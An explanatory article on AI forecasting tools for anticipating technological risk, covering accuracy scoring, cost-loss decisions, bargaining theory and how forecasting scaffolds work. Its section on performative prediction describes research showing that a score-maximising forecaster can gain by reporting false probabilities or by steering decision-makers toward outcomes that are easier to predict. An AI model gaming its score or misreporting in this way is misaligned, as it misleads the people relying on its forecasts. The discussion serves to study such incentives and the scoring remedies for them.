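# AI forecasting tools for anticipating new technological risks

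## AI forecasting tools and the claims made for them

An AI forecasting tool is a computer system that takes a question about the future and returns a probability, usually with written reasons. Some tools can also return a distribution, such as a spread of possible dates with a likelihood for each. The tools use one or more language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A program called a scaffold makes the models search for information, split the question into parts, forecast several times and combine the results. The companies FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell such tools.

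The blogger Scott Alexander described a typical query in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander asked FutureSearch's tool how likely it was that the rate of such infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The query took five minutes and cost $8. The tool put the probability at 7%, and provided 212 sources and a short explanation listing four obstacles. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work on vaccines have failed. Under the project's own plan, a product is five to seven years or more from the market, which leaves little time for trials and mass adoption. Few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. The United States does not routinely count colds across the population, so even a real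 halving would be hard to demonstrate.

Preseen's tool gave 8.8% on the same question, and a human expert gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the wording. The agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since all three could draw on the same published material and the deadline is fourteen years off. The tools have plainly lowered the price of a forecast. A team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026). *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by the political scientists of Bright Line Watch, sets probabilities and reasons from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside the forecasts of experts and of users of the forecasting website Metaculus.

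### Weather models and prediction markets

Computer models have forecast the weather and the spread of disease for decades, with each model handling one subject. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained its AI ensemble model on reconstructions of the world's weather from 1979 to 2017 and on its own later analyses. ECMWF has run the model in daily operation since July 2025. Like language models, it uses transformers, a family of neural networks, but it can forecast only the weather.

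Flu forecasts are just as specialised. *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gave a likely range of 8,300 to 34,400 new admissions across the United States for the week ending November 28, 2026. The CDC combined 46 forecasts from 36 groups to produce this range, and warns that such combinations may miss rapid changes in trend.

Models like these predict a quantity that is measured again every day or week, so their makers can keep checking and correcting them. A tool built on language models lacks much of this advantage, but it can take any question that a person can put into words, including questions about events that will happen once or never.

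Prediction markets, which are exchanges where people trade contracts on events, come closer to that breadth. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. When the contract trades at $0.60, observers commonly read the price as a 60% chance that the event will happen. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these exchanges in the United States. Trading on them passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

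A market price pools the judgement of everyone willing to stake money, so it exists only where enough people want to trade, whereas an AI forecasting tool needs only one person with a question. But traders lose money when they are wrong, while a tool's maker loses nothing from a wrong answer unless somebody tracks the tool's accuracy.

### Keeping score

Most predictions in public life are too vague to score. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that if an adviser warns that a policy "might" lead to war, listeners could take the word to mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance. Predictions also tend to assume "all else equal", a condition that is never met outside a laboratory. And when the predicted event doesn't happen, the forecaster can still say that it almost did, or that it eventually will.

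A scorable question rules out those escapes by naming an event that an outsider could check and setting a deadline. Ideally, it also states which source will settle any doubt. Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021) lists a question from an American tournament about whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by September 30, 2011. Turning a vague worry into a question like that takes work and can lose part of the original meaning. Alexander's question about colds could refer to the total number of infections or to the number of people who catch one, and a forecaster might reasonably give a different answer for each.

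A probability forecast is a dated estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that an event will happen. Resolution is the settling of a forecasting question once its outcome is known. A track record is the set of a forecaster's past forecasts that have been resolved and scored.

A base rate is how often similar events have happened before. If regulators approved 30 of the last 100 drugs to reach a certain stage of testing, 30% is a sensible first estimate of the next drug's chance of approval. Forecasters then adjust for whatever is unusual about the case. They also have to decide which past events count as similar, and for a technology with no close precedent, that choice can largely determine the forecast.

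Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 20% probability to each of many events, about a fifth of them happen.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It comes from meteorology, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up a dispute, by then more than half a century old, about how to judge weather forecasts. For each question, take the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all N questions:

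Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecast of 1.0 for an event that never happens scores 1, the worst possible result.

Forecasters also get their best (lowest) expected score under this formula by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the true chance is 80%. Reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 1.0 gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and retreating to 0.5 gives 0.25. More generally, if the forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

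A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If 20 of 100 questions turn out "yes", someone who answers 0.2 every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), but gives no indication of which events to worry about. Suppose a second forecaster gives 0.8 to 20 of the questions, 16 of which turn out "yes", and 0.05 to the other 80, 4 of which turn out "yes". This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.07, and the improvement comes entirely from distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

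A Brier score means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were, since anyone can score close to zero on easy ones, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Researchers therefore compare forecasters on the same questions, and they usually compare AI systems with a group of people known as superforecasters.

Superforecasters are people who ranked among the most accurate participants in large forecasting tournaments. The idea comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which won a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2011. Each year the project moved its best 2% of forecasters into elite teams. Tetlock and colleagues found that these forecasters did not slip back towards the average the next year, as they would have if they had only been lucky.

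### The 2025 proposal

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) consider forecasting tools as a defence against existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They regard rapid AI progress as the greatest source of such risk today, but argue that AI can also supply some of the defences and that people should build these early and deliberately.

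The paper sorts promising applications into three groups: tools that help people understand what is coming, tools that help them coordinate, and tools aimed at particular dangers, such as software to screen for pandemic pathogens. AI forecasting tools come first in the first group. The paper's rationale for this group is that people are more likely to handle a new challenge well if they can see it coming and have good ideas about what to do.

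Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wrote just two sentences about forecasting itself. They suggested that high-quality forecasts, "especially of novel technological developments and their strategic implications", could help people anticipate and prepare for key challenges, and that AI systems with "strong general track records" could, if people trusted them enough, help to "align expectations between parties". Nobody can have a track record on a technology that does not exist yet, so a "general" record on elections, prices and court cases would have to count as evidence about it.

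Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect companies to build most valuable applications fairly soon after they become feasible, and doubt that anyone could bring an important one forward by decades. Speeding one up by months or a few years seems possible, especially for applications that investors overlook. They argue that even a small head start could matter when AI is improving quickly, because it could put a protective capability in place before the dangerous capability it guards against.

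They suggest gaining that time by collecting specialised data, designing ways to grade performance, building scaffolds, persuading AI companies and governments to devote computing power to the task, and removing non-AI obstacles, such as the lack of a trusted brand. They think that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on applications like these.

The commercial half of this prediction has largely come true for forecasting. One of Preseen's founders told The Straits Times in October 2026 that hedge funds are the quickest to buy (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). Traders pay for accuracy on questions that resolve soon, so companies have much less reason to find out how well their tools forecast a technology ten years away.

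Lukas Finnveden's essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), which the proposal cites, had already identified that gap. Finnveden grouped forecasting questions by how far ahead they look. Questions about tomorrow's news resolve so fast that developers can train a system on huge numbers of them. Questions one to twelve months out supply less data, but enough to learn which kinds of reasoning work. Beyond a year, he expected no outcomes to train on, so developers would have to apply lessons from the shorter-term questions and rely on human feedback. He also saw value in starting early, because a system in use today begins building the track record people will later judge it by.

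### What the finished tools might look like

Forethought's *Design sketches* (February 2026) adds some detail to the two sentences in the table by describing three imagined products. These products are aims, although companies already sell something close to the simplest one.

"Ambient superforecasting" would make a forecast as easy to get as a web search. A user types a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system proposes several precise versions and looks up comparable past cases and current information for each. It then reports probabilities in terms that suit the user and explains how the precise questions might differ from what the user had in mind. It might also warn the user when its record on the subject is weak. Alexander's query about colds had many of these features, but he had to make the question precise himself.

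The next sketch is scenario planning on demand. The user describes a situation and a possible action, and the system simulates hundreds of futures in ordinary language, then reports how often each outcome occurred and which events it depended on.

The last is automated open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of public information. A reader who selects a news item about a company's announcement, for example, would get a short report on the likely incentives behind it and what else could be inferred. Such reports concern the present more than the future, but forecasts about rivals depend heavily on knowing what they are doing now.

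Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users, with the public benefiting mostly through them. It calls trust the central challenge and would like it to rest on track records. It also warns that schemers could use good foresight as easily as anyone else, and that the richest users could outmanoeuvre the rest if accuracy keeps rising with spending on computation. It guesses that the tools would do more good than harm, particularly if many people have them, but describes this as a judgement call to revisit.

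### Three separate claims

The proposal depends on three claims: that the tools are accurate, that they are also accurate about new technologies and their strategic consequences, and that parties who disagree would rely on the same tool. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

Of the claims made for AI forecasting tools, accuracy has the most evidence. On questions that resolve within weeks or months, the best tools now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that the professional forecasters Metaculus selects outperformed the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that could easily be chance. Forethought argues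 that even a system that is mediocre by superforecaster standards could improve on intuition and punditry if it fitted smoothly into people's work.

It is much less clear whether that skill extends to new technology, and strategic consequences are harder to forecast than the technology itself. Strategic consequences are the changes a technology makes to what governments, companies or armed groups can do to one another, and to what they then decide to do. Suppose one state is developing sensors that could track submarines across an entire ocean. Whether the sensors will work by 2032 is a question about technology. A question about strategic consequences is whether, if they do work, a rival that keeps nuclear missiles on submarines will start building more missiles on land within three years.

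No base rate covers that situation exactly. The best evidence would be in classified files, and the rival's leaders may not have made up their minds. If the sensors never work, the question will never resolve in a way that tests the forecast. Forethought concedes that base rates help least on some of the most important questions, and that language models often give no sign that a question is outside what they handle well. Astral Codex Ten says the next task for research is to learn how much less successful the tools are on questions about what would follow from an event, the effects of a policy, AI progress and the distant future.

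A good forecasting score cannot establish that opposing parties would rely on the same tool, because that depends on how people behave. Tetlock and colleagues hoped that forecasting tournaments would calm polarised debates, because a side that kept losing would come under pressure to reconsider. In those tournaments, the opponents make the forecasts themselves and stake their own reputations. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's claim instead requires both parties to defer to an outside system, perhaps on the very question they disagree about.

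In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes asking two of the tools for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. People who share his concerns about AI have put money and effort into such a treaty, and he reports an "uh oh" moment on seeing the numbers. He then set them aside because he thought the question probably lay outside the range where the tools are good. He may well be right, but until someone shows that the tools' accuracy carries over to questions of this kind, anyone who dislikes an answer can give the same reason for ignoring it.

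Finnveden argues in a 2024 essay that people may be more willing to back a new forecasting method before they know its results, since most expect it to support what they already believe. That would be a reason to agree on a tool early, before it produces a result that one side cannot accept.

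## Why forecasts could help people prepare and help rivals agree

A forecast helps people prepare when it changes what they do. Meteorologists have long studied this with the cost-loss model, in which someone can either pay a fixed cost C for a precaution or do nothing and suffer a loss L if the feared event happens. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth its price when pL is greater than C, which gives the rule:

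Take the precaution when p > C/L

Suppose a hospital group can spend $1 million on backup systems that would spare it a $20 million loss from a new kind of cyberattack. Its costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the backups | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 20 | 0 |

The threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The group currently puts the chance of an attack at 3%, which makes the expected loss $0.6 million, so it does nothing. An AI forecasting tool then correctly estimates the chance at 10%. The group now pays $1 million instead of carrying an expected loss of $2 million, so the forecast was worth $1 million. A correct change from 3% to 4% would have been worth nothing, because the group would still have done nothing.

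Now suppose the true chance was 3% and the tool's estimate of 10% was too high. The group spends $1 million to remove an expected loss of $0.6 million, wasting $0.4 million on average. The opposite mistake, an estimate of 3% when the true chance is 10%, costs it $1 million on average. Both estimates are off by seven percentage points, so both add 0.0049 to the expected Brier score. A forecast of 50% when the true chance is 57% would add the same amount but cost the group nothing, because it would spend the $1 million either way.

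A buyer doesn't know beforehand whether a forecast will raise or lower the estimated risk, so the price of a tool should depend on its average effect. Suppose the group faces many threats like this one, with an average probability of 3%. A well-calibrated tool gives 10% for a fifth of them and 1.25% for the rest. If the group buys protection only against the threats rated 10%, its average cost per threat falls from $600,000 to $400,000, so it should pay up to $200,000 for each forecast. Perfect foresight would cut the cost to $30,000, so the tool achieves about 35% of the possible saving.

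Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, calculated that percentage for models that forecast the severity of American flu seasons. They found no clear relationship between a model's value to a decision-maker and its official accuracy ranking. Averaged over a wide range of cost-loss ratios, the best model achieved 47% of the possible saving, while following the worst would have cost far more than relying on the historical frequency of severe seasons.

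Even the best model was useful only to some people. It gave a 54.5% chance of a severe season before the only one in the data, and no more than 38.5% before any other season. Someone who prepares at 50% would therefore have prepared only in the right year, while someone who waits for 60% would never have prepared. One severe season is weak evidence for ranking flu models, but the example shows why a single accuracy score isn't enough to tell whether a forecast is worth having.

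Acting on low probabilities also produces many false alarms, which can lead people to ignore later warnings. If the hospital group acts on every well-calibrated forecast of 10%, nine out of ten of its precautions will prove unnecessary. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the same arithmetic to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who leave their work for an hour lose about $60, and a wolf that takes three sheep costs the village $600. The boy should therefore call for help whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, even though up to 90% of his calls would be false alarms, but in the fable the villagers stopped coming after two or three.

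Roulston and Smith then assumed that fewer people obey warnings as false alarms become more common. In the simplest version of their model, when precautions cost very little compared with the loss, the best threshold for issuing a warning is about 58%. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. Raising the threshold helps much less when confident forecasts are rare and people have little patience with false alarms, which is probably true of most warnings about new technology. Roulston and Smith advised publishing the probability and letting each user choose a threshold. AI forecasting tools do publish the probability, but an official who has paid for nine unneeded precautions in a row may still fail to win support for a tenth.

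### Time to prepare

The cost-loss rule assumes that the forecast arrives early enough for the precaution to work fully. If a late warning leaves time to prevent only a share e of the loss, the threshold for acting rises to C/(eL). For the hospital group, the threshold rises from 5% to 10% if only half the loss can still be prevented, and to 50% if only a tenth can. An estimate of 7% can therefore justify the precaution two years ahead but be too low to justify it three months ahead.

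Forecasters usually know less two years before an event than three months before it, but waiting doesn't always help. When Gerlee and colleagues compared flu forecasts made at the start of the season with forecasts made one to five weeks later, one model's forecasts became more valuable and another's became less valuable. Sometimes a cheap first step makes the choice easier. For example, the hospital group might pay for the engineering plans now and decide on the equipment later.

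For dangerous technologies, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt care most about the order in which threats and defences arrive. Suppose AI capable of designing a pandemic virus is due in 24 months, and a system for screening DNA orders, which could stop someone from making the virus, is due in 27. Finishing the screening system four months sooner would make it ready a month before the AI. The same four months would matter less for a defence due in 40 months, since it would still arrive a year after the AI.

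Real forecasts of such dates are much vaguer than that. If the errors in the two dates are independent, each with a standard deviation of 12 months, the danger has a 57% chance of arriving before the screening system. Speeding up the screening by four months cuts this to 48%. Whether this modest gain justifies the expense again depends on C and L.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that people can often speed up a protective technology on their own, whereas delaying a dangerous one may need everyone's consent. A forecast of which defence will be late is therefore useful even to people who can't influence those building the dangerous technology.

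### Bargaining with different expectations

The claim that trusted tools could help by aligning expectations needs a theory of how different expectations do harm, and the best-known one comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war harms both sides and both would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting.

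In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. A can expect p − c_A from a war, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than that. B can expect 1 − p − c_B, so it prefers any deal that gives A less than p + c_B. Every division between those two limits is better for both sides than war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width is c_A + c_B.

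He illustrates it with two people dividing $100, who can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80 and will accept no less, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both.

Mutual optimism of this kind can prevent a deal even when neither side is certain of winning. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A will accept no less than 0.6 of the prize (0.7 − 0.1) and B will concede no more than 0.5 (0.4 + 0.1), so no division satisfies both. If they come to share an estimate of 0.55, both would accept any deal that gives A between 0.45 and 0.65.

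A deal is possible even if the two estimates differ, as long as A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by no more than the combined cost of fighting, which is 0.2 here. If a tool moved A's estimate only to 0.6 and B's only to 0.45, they could still settle between 0.5 and 0.55. Fearon notes that legal scholars explain costly lawsuits in much the same way, so the argument also applies to disputes well short of war.

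Even a wrong estimate would open a bargaining range if both sides shared it. If both accepted an estimate of 0.8 when the truth was 0.55, they would agree to give A between 0.7 and 0.9. B would keep at most 0.3, although fighting was worth 0.35 to it. A government that suspects such an error has good reason to reject the tool, so accuracy matters even when the tool's only purpose is to get people to agree.

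Whether a forecasting tool could bring the estimates together depends on why they differ. Fearon says emotion may lead leaders to believe their own patriotic speeches, or the problem may be so complex that their analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts. A tool might help with both. But Fearon sets these causes aside as failures of rationality and concentrates on leaders who know something the other side does not. A tool that relies on public sources can't reveal what either side is hiding.

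### Why honest people should not agree to disagree

Suppose two people start from the same probabilities and revise them rationally as they learn different things. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if their resulting estimates of an event are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. "Common knowledge" means that both people know the two estimates, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

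Another rational person's estimate is evidence. For example, analysts from two countries might both begin by giving a new missile defence a 50% chance of working. Each then secretly watches a separate test. A working system passes 80% of its tests and a faulty one passes 20%, so an analyst who sees a pass moves to 80% and one who sees a failure moves to 20%. Once they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. If one saw a pass and the other a failure, the results cancel and both return to 50%. If both saw a pass, both announce 80% and then move up to 94%. Because they are pooling evidence, their shared estimate need not lie between the ones they announced.

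Fearon cites the theorem to support economist John Harsanyi's view that rational people with the same information should reach the same probabilities. If that is right, a lasting disagreement between governments means at least one condition of the theorem does not hold.

Rivals usually fail to agree on forecasts for several reasons at once. They start with different probabilities, and on new technology their initial views about how fast things change can outweigh the evidence. They make mistakes in reasoning and suspect their opponents of making worse ones. In a negotiation, they also have reasons to lie about their estimates. A tool that both sides accept could give them a common starting point and apply the same reasoning for each, but it couldn't stop them from lying.

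The sides would also have to know they were looking at the same forecast. Forethought expects widely available analyses to create this common knowledge and to make it harder to exploit other people's ignorance. Two governments that consult the same tool in secret would gain much less, since neither could be sure what forecast the other had seen.

### When agreement on the odds is not enough

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 fits the theory of mutual optimism. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Fearon attributes much of the difference to secrets. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew far better than outsiders how good its army had become. Japan could not persuade the Russians by announcing this, because they would have had no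 reason to believe it, and revealing its plan of attack would have spoiled it.

An AI forecasting tool would probably have made matters worse before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Most European observers, like the Russians themselves, expected Russia to win, so a tool that summarised public knowledge would have reinforced Russia's mistake. Japan's leaders had a more accurate view of their chances and would have ignored the tool.

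Bluffing creates a similar problem. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The warnings had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to exaggerate. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". In Fearon's model, a state learns nothing from a statement its rival can make without risk or sacrifice, because the rival will say whatever gets it the best deal. Forecasting tools also take such statements as input, and have to discount them in the same way.

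Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI negotiation tools could process each side's private information while keeping it completely confidential. With a forecasting tool that worked this way, both governments would enter their secrets and see only the resulting probability. This would remove the fear of exposing a war plan, at least if the probability itself didn't reveal too much. Governments would still be tempted to enter false figures, so somebody would have to verify them.

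People who agree on the odds can still disagree about what to do. Suppose a company and a government agency both accept a 10% chance that a new product will cause a serious accident. The agency would bear most of the damage and will tolerate a risk of up to 5%, while the company would bear little of it and will tolerate up to 20%. The agency therefore wants to delay the product and the company wants to launch it, though neither has misread the forecast.

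States can also agree about who would win but be unsure how much the other side minds fighting. Take the shared estimate of 0.55 again, and suppose A thinks B's cost of fighting is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. If A demands 0.65, B will give in either way. If A demands 0.95, B will give in only if its cost is 0.4, and otherwise there will be a war, which is worth 0.45 to A. The larger demand is therefore worth 0.7 to A on average, more than the 0.65 it could get safely, but it carries a 50% chance of war.

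A shared forecast can even reveal an advantage that makes peace unstable. Suppose both sides know that A would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first, and with probability 0.4 if B did. A will keep the peace only for a share of at least 0.6, and B will concede at most 0.5. These limits are the same as in the case of mutual optimism, although here the two sides agree about everything but neither can convincingly promise not to attack. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to cause a war by themselves. He thinks they more often shrink the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to solve.

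Forecasts of growing power are more troubling, because a tool for anticipating new technology is meant to provide something close to them. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1 a year. Each values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit this year, so permanent possession is worth 10. A would win a war today with probability 0.4, but a new weapon will raise that probability to 0.7 from next year. War would reduce B's payoff by 1.

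If B attacks now, it has a 0.6 chance of a prize worth 10, for an expected value of 6 − 1 = 5. If it waits, the most A can offer is the whole territory for this year, worth 1. From next year A will be strong enough to leave B with only 0.2 a year, which is worth 1.8 today. Waiting therefore gives B at most 2.8, so it attacks. A would promise to stay moderate, but B cannot enforce the promise. If neither side had foreseen the weapon, B would have had no reason to strike early. Fearon observes that preventive wars of this kind happen partly because the two sides agree about relative power.

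The same forecast could also lead to a settlement. A has a reason to limit its new weapon, or to give up some other source of strength, if that would keep B from attacking. The earlier both sides see the danger, the longer they have to negotiate such a limit and a way to check that A keeps to it. Without that check, B would mostly learn from an early forecast how long it has left to attack.

Rivals may also respond to a forecast by racing. If two countries learn that a weapon is feasible within five years and would give its first owner a lasting advantage, each has a new reason to start building it. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, argued that AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need powerful forecasting tools at about the same time so that they can keep one another in check. Shared access would stop any one of them from exploiting a private forecast, but it would not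 reduce the reward for building the weapon first.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts, which the discussion so far has left out. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that some of these predictions help cause the outcome they predict, while others help prevent it. Prevention is often the purpose. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a doctor predicts an illness in the hope of preventing it.

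The hospital group might ask the tool how likely a cyberattack is to shut its hospitals down. If the chance is 10% without backups and 1% with them, and the group buys backups whenever the forecast exceeds 5%, no forecast it reads can be correct. If the tool gives 10%, the group buys backups and the chance falls to 1%. If the tool gives 1%, the group does nothing and the chance stays at 10%.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of a forecast that Covid cases will rise, which leads governments to impose measures that keep cases down. They call a forecast correct if it equals the probability that results from publishing it, and show that a correct forecast may not exist.

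Ordinary scoring unfairly penalizes forecasters who help prevent disasters. Suppose one tool gives a 10% chance of a disaster, and the hospital group acts on the forecast, lowering the true chance to 1%. A rival tool that gave 1% on the same question would get a better expected Brier score, 0.010 against 0.018 (lower is better). Over many such questions, only one in a hundred of the first tool's 10% warnings would come true, so its forecasts would look alarmist. Anyone who judges a tool by its past warnings therefore needs to know which ones people acted on.

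A forecast can also cause trouble by making itself true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Because readers react to the forecast, 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The 10% and 90% forecasts also have the same expected Brier score, so the score does not favour 10%, even though publishing it would make a bank run much less likely. A published forecast of war could make itself true in much the same way if each side mobilised after reading it.

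A forecaster who cares only about the score may do better by giving a number that is wrong. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that it rewards honesty, but this is guaranteed only when the forecast has no effect on the event. Suppose that a forecast of 40% would be correct, and that every point taken off the forecast takes half a point off the true chance. An honest forecast of 40% gets an expected score of 0.24. A forecast of 0% lowers the true chance to 20%, so it is wrong, but it gets a better expected score of 0.20, since lower Brier scores are better.

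Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, when a forecast can influence the event it predicts, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the probability it produces. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. An accurate track record doesn't rule out such influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape events while no practical test can distinguish their predictions from the real outcomes.

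### Repairing the score

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, added audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasting and constructed simple scoring rules that remove the incentive to manipulate events. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if a forecast can only shift a yes-or-no question to a limited degree, some scoring rule will bring the forecaster's best report as close to honesty as one likes. But such a rule rewards accuracy very unevenly, and could pay a forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. They also proved that no scoring rule can achieve the same precision when there are three or more possible outcomes.

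They also considered changing how the forecaster learns. The system treats the latest results as fixed, fits its next forecast to them, and repeats, rather than choosing the forecast that will lead to the best score. In the example with the 40% forecast, if the system starts at 0%, the event happens 20% of the time. It then forecasts 20%, and the event happens 30% of the time. When it forecasts 30%, the event happens 35% of the time, and the forecasts gradually approach the honest answer of 40%. Perdomo and colleagues call this end point performatively stable. The method needs the situation to recur many times. It also doesn't choose between several stable forecasts, so in the bank example it could settle on one that sustains the panic.

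Conditional forecasts avoid part of the problem. The hospital group's tool could give a 10% chance of a shutdown without backups and a 1% chance with them. Both numbers stay correct whatever the group decides, and they are more useful together than alone. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditioned on.

Scoring a conditional forecast is harder, since people see only the outcome of the action they took. Suppose a manager wants a project to succeed and can choose plan A, with a 50% chance, or plan B, with a 25% chance. A forecaster who reports both honestly leads the manager to choose plan A and gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecaster who falsely gives plan A a 20% chance leads the manager to choose plan B, which is easier to predict, and gets 0.19. The false forecast goes untested because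 the manager never tries plan A.

One remedy in Boeken and colleagues' paper is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out for the person who made it, with a bonus for accuracy too small to make encouraging a worse decision worthwhile. Both forecasters then want the manager to choose plan A. Another remedy is to subtract an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was, so that forecasters gain nothing by steering people towards easy questions. That estimate requires at least two observed cases for each action taken, so this remedy doesn't work for a technology that the world will introduce only once. The paper also mentions Rubi Hudson's proposal to make several forecasters compete, with one forecaster's gain being another's loss.

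These remedies work better for a hospital group deciding whether to buy backups than for rival states. A published forecast about a new weapon may change research budgets, alliances and military plans in several countries at once. Conditional forecasts would have to specify all of those responses to keep their own publication from affecting their accuracy.

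## How the tools make a forecast

FutureSearch's tool took five minutes to answer Alexander's question about halving respiratory infections by 2040. His essay in Astral Codex Ten describes only part of what the tool did. Other makers have published their designs in more detail, and most of their tools follow much the same steps.

### From a question to evidence

A forecast starts with the wording of the question. Alexander's question gives no baseline year for the halving in infections, and according to the tool's explanation, pandemic-era behaviour distorts the figures for 2020 to 2026. Halving infections from an unusually quiet year would be harder than halving them from 2019. Alexander advises people who use an ordinary chatbot to have it rewrite a vague question and check the new version with them before it forecasts.

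A mistake at this stage can ruin the rest of the forecast. Metaculus (2026), a synthesis of eleven of Metaculus's own analyses, describes a common mistake among the AI forecasting tools, or "bots", in its tournaments. The bots treat a question that is still open as already resolved and submit a forecast close to 0% or 100%. Even carefully written questions can fail, and Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament.

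The tool then needs a starting estimate. Metaculus enters dozens of its own simple bots, all with the same prompt of about 30 lines. A search service supplies recent news. Before giving a probability, the language model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes.

The prompt also includes advice to put extra weight on the status quo, since "the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice suits ordinary questions, and two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved no. But it also builds in a presumption against sudden change, which is what people worried about new technology most want to foresee.

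For the cold question, the status quo is that people keep catching colds at the usual rate. Besides the failed vaccine research, FutureSearch's tool cited the Covid lockdowns as a natural experiment. The lockdowns changed people's behaviour more than any health campaign could, yet infections with rhinoviruses, the most common cause of colds, fell only modestly and rebounded immediately.

Two minutes into the search, the tool had started three subagents (copies of the model that each follow their own line of research) and read 16 websites. Without being told to, it was looking into whether air-cleaning equipment that meets an American standard for controlling airborne infection could spread to ordinary homes. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe the same approach in *AIA Forecaster*. Each agent in the tool they built at the investment firm Bridgewater chooses its next search based on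 what its last one found.

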